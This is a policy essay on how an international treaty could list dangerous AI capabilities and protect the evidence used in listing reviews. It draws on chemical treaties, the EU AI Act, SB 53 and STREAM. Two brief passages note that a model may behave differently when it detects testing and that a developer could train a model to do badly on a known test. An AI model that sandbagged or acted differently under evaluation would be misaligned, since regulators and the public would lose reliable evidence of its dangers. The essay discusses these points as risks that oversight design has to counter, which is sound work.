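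AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than the earlier industries had. A full account of how a model helped someone with a dangerous virus might help the next person who tried, whereas a study of lung cancer in smokers carried no such risk. Competitors could also profit from some of the details. Because these reasons are often sound, a committee cannot easily tell when a developer is misusing them, which makes delay easier.

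Unlike a fibre, an AI model can behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. A reassuring result may therefore be wrong even if the developer reported it honestly, which makes delay easier.

Governments' interest in their own AI companies may matter more than any of this. Canada opposed listing chrysotile until its mines closed, and few national industries are as valuable as advanced AI. Birhane and her co-authors cite American measures against state AI laws and European plans to simplify the EU's AI Act as signs that governments now share the companies' aims. Under a consensus rule like that of the Rotterdam Convention, one government with a leading developer could block a listing without addressing the evidence. Majority voting would make this harder, but a treaty would achieve little if the developer's home country had opted out.

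National rivalry could also speed up a listing. DuPont wanted a treaty partly so that its European competitors would face the same rules. A government that had already restricted its own AI developers would have the same reason to want rules for foreign developers, and its own developers might lobby for the listing too.

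## Safeguards for evidence in AI rules and treaty proposals, 2025 to 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty in force lists dangerous AI capabilities, and no published draft appears to combine such a list with a procedure for reviewing additions to it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, contains general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The nearest equivalents to a listing are thresholds in European and American laws and in one draft treaty. Most are based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure than its capabilities.

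### Proposals for an international agreement

Governments have discussed a treaty only in outline. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In the same week, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight of the most advanced models. A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, and governments usually negotiate detailed controls later. They adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 without any limits on CFCs, then set limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Governments could likewise add a list of AI capabilities after agreeing on a framework convention.

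The United States has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with four layers of controls, among them outside evaluators and independent board oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could confirm this without examining how a criminal might use the system. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, notes that it does not legally compel the companies to act.

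On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers had used "super intelligence" for AI that surpasses humans at almost everything. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) points out that the order applies the term to all AI, so the term can no longer mark the point at which a system needs closer checks. A treaty would have to define that point itself, preferably with test results.

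The most detailed draft treaty limits training instead of capabilities. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training.

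That problem would affect any capability list. A listing could restrict how a developer uses or releases a model, but it could not prevent the training run that first produced the capability. The draft partly addresses this by letting its technical body request copies of a model during training and pause the run if the copies show worrying abilities.

Limits on computing power also give inspectors evidence that does not come from the developer's tests. The draft would allow clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips only in monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors could enforce much of the limit by finding and counting chips. But better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computing power, so the draft also restricts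 research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe.

The draft contains one list, which names the permitted training techniques. A chemical is normally legal until governments list it, whereas any training run above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on this list. Developers would therefore want techniques added quickly, and would have more reason to exaggerate the evidence of safety than to ask for years of further study.

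### What European and American laws require

Among existing laws, the EU's AI Act has the procedure closest to a treaty listing. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in an annex such as benchmark results and the number of users. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it covers. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission decides, so a single government cannot block the decision.

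Developers can show that they meet the Act's safety duties by following a code of practice that independent experts gave the Commission in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. When signatories release a model, they send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the public may see only a summary of the report.

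The American state laws require less outside testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a report that includes how far they involved external evaluators. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act follows much of SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that New York legislators were considering annual third-party audits, but the final law does not require them.

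| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| External evaluation | In the code, with exceptions | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
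| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Under a general EU directive | For employees who work on serious risks | No specific section |

The European rules have the strongest enforcement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and to test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Act generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally, although, as Bello observes, the most capable models are often unreleased.

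California law partly fills that gap. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the summaries go to one state agency, and the developers write them themselves.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Of the provisions in these laws, this one comes closest to banning manufactured doubt. It would be hard to apply to a sentence such as Anthropic's "but not yet by a factor of 2", which matched the company's best estimate but didn't mention how uncertain that estimate was.

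The whistleblower section protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR could have less protection than one who took it to the attorney general, even if METR was better able to judge it.

The training threshold in both state laws may also miss important models. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so duties that apply only to frontier models may not cover them, depending on how regulators count later rounds of training. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but another developer might not. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that governments be able to replace training operations as the measure, as well as change the threshold. SB 53 requires California's technology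 department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them.

Congress could also override the state laws. Basu reports that the White House accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so federal rules could be stricter or weaker.

### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General selected the candidates after an open call, whereas governments each choose their own expert for the Stockholm Convention's review committee. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve.

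Members must disclose possible conflicts of interest, but a job at an AI company does not disqualify them. The founding resolution does not specify what should happen after a member declares a conflict. The Stockholm rules are weak in other ways, but they do set out how a member can be suspended.

The United States voted against the panel's appointments, joined only by Paraguay, and argued that the UN was exceeding its role. This was the most prominent criticism of the panel, and it had little to do with the members' interests. A company's critics could object that disclosure alone is too weak, while its supporters could reply that a panel without industry researchers might misunderstand how developers test their models. Schäffer and colleagues' proposal for the new chemicals panel would address both concerns by letting experts with conflicts of interest supply evidence but not write the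 conclusions.

Even with better conflict-of-interest rules, the panel would still depend on other people's evidence, because it summarises existing research on non-military AI and does not test models. It also cannot list capabilities or models, so a treaty that relied on it would need a separate committee to decide which ones met the criteria.

### What a reader can check with STREAM

STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would help such a committee read developers' evidence. McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test addresses, how the test works, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored, and what the developer concluded. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting it partly, and none for missing it. The information must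 be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a comparison with human scores that readers have to look up elsewhere.

The researchers consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. They also asked five people to use a nearly final version to score two recent reports, then clarified the wording based on the feedback. The clearer wording should help different readers give similar scores, though the trial covered only two reports.

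One of the most useful criteria is that developers state in advance what result would rule a danger in or out. For example, a hypothetical developer could register with an outside body that a score below 60 per cent on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill. The figure comes from the average score of science students. Readers can then check whether the developer changed the threshold after seeing the result.

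A reader also needs to know how many questions the test had. Another invented example in the standard has 48. If a model answers 28 of them correctly, it scores 58 per cent, just below the 60 per cent threshold. If the questions are a random sample and each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 48), or about 7 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 72 per cent, so the test has not shown that the model's true ability is below the threshold. The whole interval would fall below 60 per cent only if the model answered 22 or fewer questions correctly. Running the same 48 questions again would not remove this uncertainty, because a different set might have been harder or easier.

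Reports under the standard should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. A committee could use this information to spot a rushed decision or a suppressed objection. But the first version covers only chemical and biological question sets, and does not fully cover trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Those trials are closer to the danger that a treaty would be meant to prevent.

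### How a listing review for AI could work

A treaty would need two separate decisions. Governments would first add a capability to an annex, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a known virus. A review committee would then decide whether a particular model had that capability, so governments would not have to vote again each time a developer released a model. The Stockholm Convention's PFOA listing has a similar structure, pairing a general definition with a separate list of known examples.

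The committee should also answer only a narrow question. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers asking an expert council to estimate the overall likelihood of a catastrophe, but notes that governments may weigh the risks differently from the council and resist letting it make that judgement. A committee that decides only whether a model meets a written criterion would leave the political choice to governments.

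Six safeguards could protect the evidence in such a review. The table separates rules that already apply to AI, proposals for AI, and rules for other products.

| Safeguard | In force for AI | Proposed for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance registration of tests | None | Thresholds set before testing (McCaslin and colleagues) | EU food safety law |
| Access and publication rights for evaluators | The European Commission's power to test models | Inspectors at training sites (Scher and colleagues) | None in the chemical treaties |
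| Confidential channel | Reports to the EU's AI Office and to California | Statements by an independent body (McCaslin and colleagues) | Business secrecy rules for chemicals |
| Adverse inference | None, though the EU can fine a developer for refusing access | Refusal of a training run if data are withheld (Scher and colleagues) | EU food safety law, in part |
| Deadlines on requests for evidence | None | Time limits on other decisions (Finke; Scher and colleagues) | None in the chemical treaties |
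| Majority vote as a last resort | None in a treaty | None in the draft treaty | Stockholm Convention and Montreal Protocol |

No AI treaty proposal combines all six, so the design that follows is an inference from these separate rules and from the chemical cases.

### Registering tests in advance

Advance registration would stop a developer from running many tests and submitting only the most convenient result. Before testing a model for a listed capability, the developer would tell the treaty's secretariat which version, test and tools it planned to use, how many times it would run the test and what score would indicate danger. The committee could then ask for every result.

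The nearest precedent is the EU's study notification rule for food safety, which penalizes violations with delay. Delay would help an AI developer that wants to avoid a listing, so the treaty would have to let the review continue without waiting for the missing results.

Registration would create a lot of paperwork, because developers test many versions of a model automatically during training. A treaty could reduce this by requiring registration only for tests of capabilities that governments have listed or are considering listing. The secretariat could keep the entries private until the review ended, so that competitors did not learn what a developer was working on.

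Registration would make selective reporting harder and riskier. Developers could still try a test informally and register it only if they expected a reassuring result. Inspectors might find traces of such trials in computing records, but a developer could describe them as ordinary product testing.

A register also would not stop a developer from training a model to do badly on a known test. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition a treaty sets, "irrespective of the intent behind it". The committee could counter this by keeping some test questions secret. Outsiders could not then check whether those questions were fair, so a second group of experts would need to review them in confidence.

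### Access and publication rights for evaluators

A developer that chooses its evaluator, limits what the evaluator sees and edits the findings can influence a review without hiding any tests. A treaty could let the committee assign evaluators and guarantee them access to a version of the model without its safeguards, as well as the right to publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with the developer. A right to publish conclusions alone is not enough for a committee that has to assess the reasoning, because the developer could still redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

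METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, or roughly half a year of one person's work. At that rate, reviewing ten developers twice a year would take about eleven full-time evaluators, which is a manageable number. Finding them would be harder, because AI companies pay very well for the rare skills needed, and most candidates would have ties to those companies.

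The most serious objection is that access creates new ways for secrets to leak. An evaluator might learn how to remove a model's safeguards, or how a developer trains models more cheaply than its rivals. Governments would also worry that another country's intelligence service had recruited the evaluator. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the inspections they propose could expose sensitive information. Their draft would let inspectors examine training data on site under supervision, but would require their access to be logged and forbid them to take away storage devices. These precautions would protect files much better than ideas, since an inspector could remember a training method without copying anything.

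Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" for third-party evaluators, which would shield good-faith testing from legal action. A treaty could go further than SB 53 by requiring governments to protect employees who give assigned evaluators information relevant to a review. Developers could reasonably ask for limits, such as a secure reporting system, to prevent staff from using an evaluation as an excuse to share unrelated secrets.

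### A confidential channel for sensitive results

Some results are too dangerous to publish, and a developer can use this as an excuse to withhold harmless ones. A confidential channel would remove that excuse. The developer would give the sensitive details to a small group of evaluators with security clearance, who would tell the committee whether the evidence met the criterion and how confident they were.

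The channel would resemble the independent statements that McCaslin and colleagues propose for public reports. SB 53 has another useful rule. A developer that redacts a published document to protect secrets must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

The main drawback is that most of the committee would have to trust people whose evidence it could not see. Such trust would be especially difficult if the cleared evaluators all came from one country. Two groups from different countries could examine the same evidence separately, though that would double the number of people who could leak it. If the groups reached different conclusions, the committee should at least learn which assumption they disagreed about.

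Developers might argue that even this goes too far, since a single leak about a biological test could do more harm than a delayed listing. That may be true for a few details, such as the exact instructions a model gave for making a virus. In those cases, the evaluators could inspect the results at the developer's site and report only a score. But a developer should not be able to use the same argument to withhold how many times it ran the test.

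### Adverse inference when evidence is withheld

Adverse inference means treating a refusal to provide evidence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. It would counter the PFAS makers' tactic of withholding results, if the committee knew or had good reason to believe that the results existed.

A developer's refusal to share test results is stronger evidence that its model has a listed capability if developers whose tests did not find the capability rarely refuse. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has the capability. Suppose also that developers withhold results 80 per cent of the time when their tests found it, and 20 per cent of the time, to protect trade secrets, when their tests did not. After a refusal, the chance that the model has the capability is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63 per cent. If developers withheld reassuring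 results 70 per cent of the time, the chance would be about 33 per cent, only slightly above the initial 30 per cent.

Adverse inference therefore works much better when developers can share sensitive results through a secure confidential channel. Developers with reassuring results then have less reason to refuse, so a refusal is stronger evidence that the results are worrying. The numbers are invented, but a committee could reason the same way without them by asking whether the developer had a safe way to comply.

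Current rules and proposals only partly address missing evidence. The EU can fine a developer for withholding information but does not automatically treat its model as dangerous. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could refuse to allow a training run if it did not receive enough access to the data. This puts the burden of providing evidence on the developer, which suits a licensing system because the developer needs permission to proceed. To create the same burden in a listing review, the committee would have to presume that a model met the criterion until the developer produced the missing evidence.

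This presumption could lead to wrong listings, for example if a small company had failed to run an expensive test or a government had ordered a developer to keep a result secret. Critics could also fairly object that it penalizes developers for silence without proof of harm. A treaty could limit the damage by applying the presumption only when a developer had a clear duty to produce the missing evidence. It could also use the presumption to justify only temporary controls, such as a duty to report who uses the model, and require positive evidence for a permanent ban.

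### Deadlines on requests for more evidence

Repeated requests for more proof could outlast an AI model's commercial life, but a deadline would limit them. Anyone asking for more evidence would have to name the test they wanted and the result that would satisfy them. The committee would set a delivery date, perhaps three months away, and would decide using the evidence it had if nothing arrived by then.

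The consequence of missing a review deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. If a missed deadline removed a candidate from the agenda, as Kazakhstan proposed for the Rotterdam Convention in 2025, objectors would gain by delaying. If it automatically placed a model under permanent controls, campaigners and rival companies would have a reason to obstruct the review instead. One compromise would be a temporary listing that lapsed after a year unless the committee confirmed it, though each side could still try to stall until a deadline passed.

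The draft by Scher and colleagues contains an emergency version of this idea, which would let the head of the technical body tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. The power would help in a crisis, but either government could end the change by withholding its approval.

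Finke recommends a fixed time period for a different decision, when to relax limits on AI. The date is easy to verify, but developers can prepare for it, and everyone who wants to influence the decision can concentrate their lobbying around it. The same would probably happen before a deadline in a listing review.

A trial that measures whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs participants, safety checks and weeks of practical work. A three-month limit could therefore lead the committee to rely on a quick question set and get the answer wrong. The committee could keep temporary controls in place and allow one extension for a registered trial already under way, but not for an open-ended research programme.

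### A majority vote as a last resort

The first five safeguards would achieve little if one government could still block the result, as has happened with chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention. An AI treaty could follow the Stockholm Convention and allow a vote when consensus fails. Governments would have to include this rule from the start, because those that already have a veto are reluctant to give it up, as supporters of voting in the Rotterdam Convention found in 2023.

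Majority voting is riskier for AI than for most chemicals, because a few countries have nearly all the leading developers. Treaty members can outvote Norway on a pesticide and still regulate most of the world market, but outvoting the United States or China on an AI capability could drive that country out of the treaty, along with many of the models it was meant to cover. Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto for this reason. They accept the risk of deadlock so that the parties whose cooperation is essential control the decisions.

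Mahmood argues that a more basic obstacle is that states of unequal strength have never agreed to limit a strategically critical technology in a way that made the leader give up its advantage or held back the weaker state's development. Some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate. If Mahmood is right, neither country will accept a vote it expects to lose.

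As a compromise, a treaty could use majority voting only for duties to share information, and require the countries with the leading developers to agree to any limits on training or use. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for special voting rules, since its adjustments need a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties. Governments with a veto could still shield their own companies from the strongest controls, but they could not use it to stop other countries from learning what a model can do.

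Governments that lost a vote would also want a way to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement that limits computing power, based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. That would give the other parties some time to respond before the departing country could build new capacity. A capability treaty might need a longer period, because a developer that already had the chips and a trained model could start using a listed capability on the day its government left.
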